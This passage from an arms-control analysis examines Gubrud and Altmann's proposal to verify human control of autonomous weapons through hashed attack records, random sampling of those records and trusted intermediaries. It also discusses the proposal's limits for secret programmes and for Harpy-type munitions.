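Altmann expects the body to wait months before requesting a record, so that its contents no longer matter to the fighting. The body could choose attacks at random or because of suspicious signs, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. The calculation for seeded errors also applies here. If 1% of the recorded attacks lacked a valid human command, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

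Random sampling cannot find an attack that nobody recorded, and a state might keep some weapons without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that routine inspections and national intelligence should reveal any secret programme large enough to threaten another state's security. That is plausible for swarms of advanced aircraft, which need extensive testing, but less convincing for small drones like the Russian one built around a widely available minicomputer.

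The secrecy problem is more manageable because the state releases only the hashes during the fighting. But to answer a challenge, it must still show the video, which may reveal how good a sensor is. A state could refuse, or say that the enemy had destroyed the control station. Refusal would look suspicious without proving anything. Jamming could also make a human-controlled attack look autonomous by blocking the code after the fire command had got through.

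A hash can show that nobody has changed a record since the device sealed it, but not that the record was accurate when sealed. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and rely on making the evidence hard to forge. Altmann adds that researchers still need to systematically study possible ways of cheating. Even an accurate record could come from an operator who approved target after target by reflex. It would prove that someone was present and gave the order, but investigators would have to examine what was on the screen, and for how long, to judge whether the operator could have recognised a mistake.

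Gubrud and Altmann propose a strict standard. A commander would need enough information to identify combatants and weigh the harm to civilians "without relying on machine assessment", including automated target recognition and even the preprocessing of raw data. Read literally, this would exclude most modern radar displays, which show heavily processed data. A workable rule would have to specify which kinds of processing a commander may rely on.

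The proposal also fits poorly with current policies, because a Harpy-type munition receives no separate command for each target that could be recorded. A state could instead seal a record of the limits the commander set before launch, the target library and the intelligence the commander consulted. Before it struck, the munition would have to transmit its position and the signal it had matched, as Altmann suggests for remotely operated weapons that destroy themselves. Investigators could then check whether the munition had stayed within its limits and whether the commander had good reason to think those limits were safe.

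The technology would not cost much, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks and hash functions are in everyday use. Altmann considers political will the main obstacle, and suggests that states could begin without a treaty by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary. A single government could similarly give its hashes to a court or an independent auditor. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would require records of target selection. This arrangement would make those records more credible, because the armed force could not rewrite one after a disputed attack without detection.
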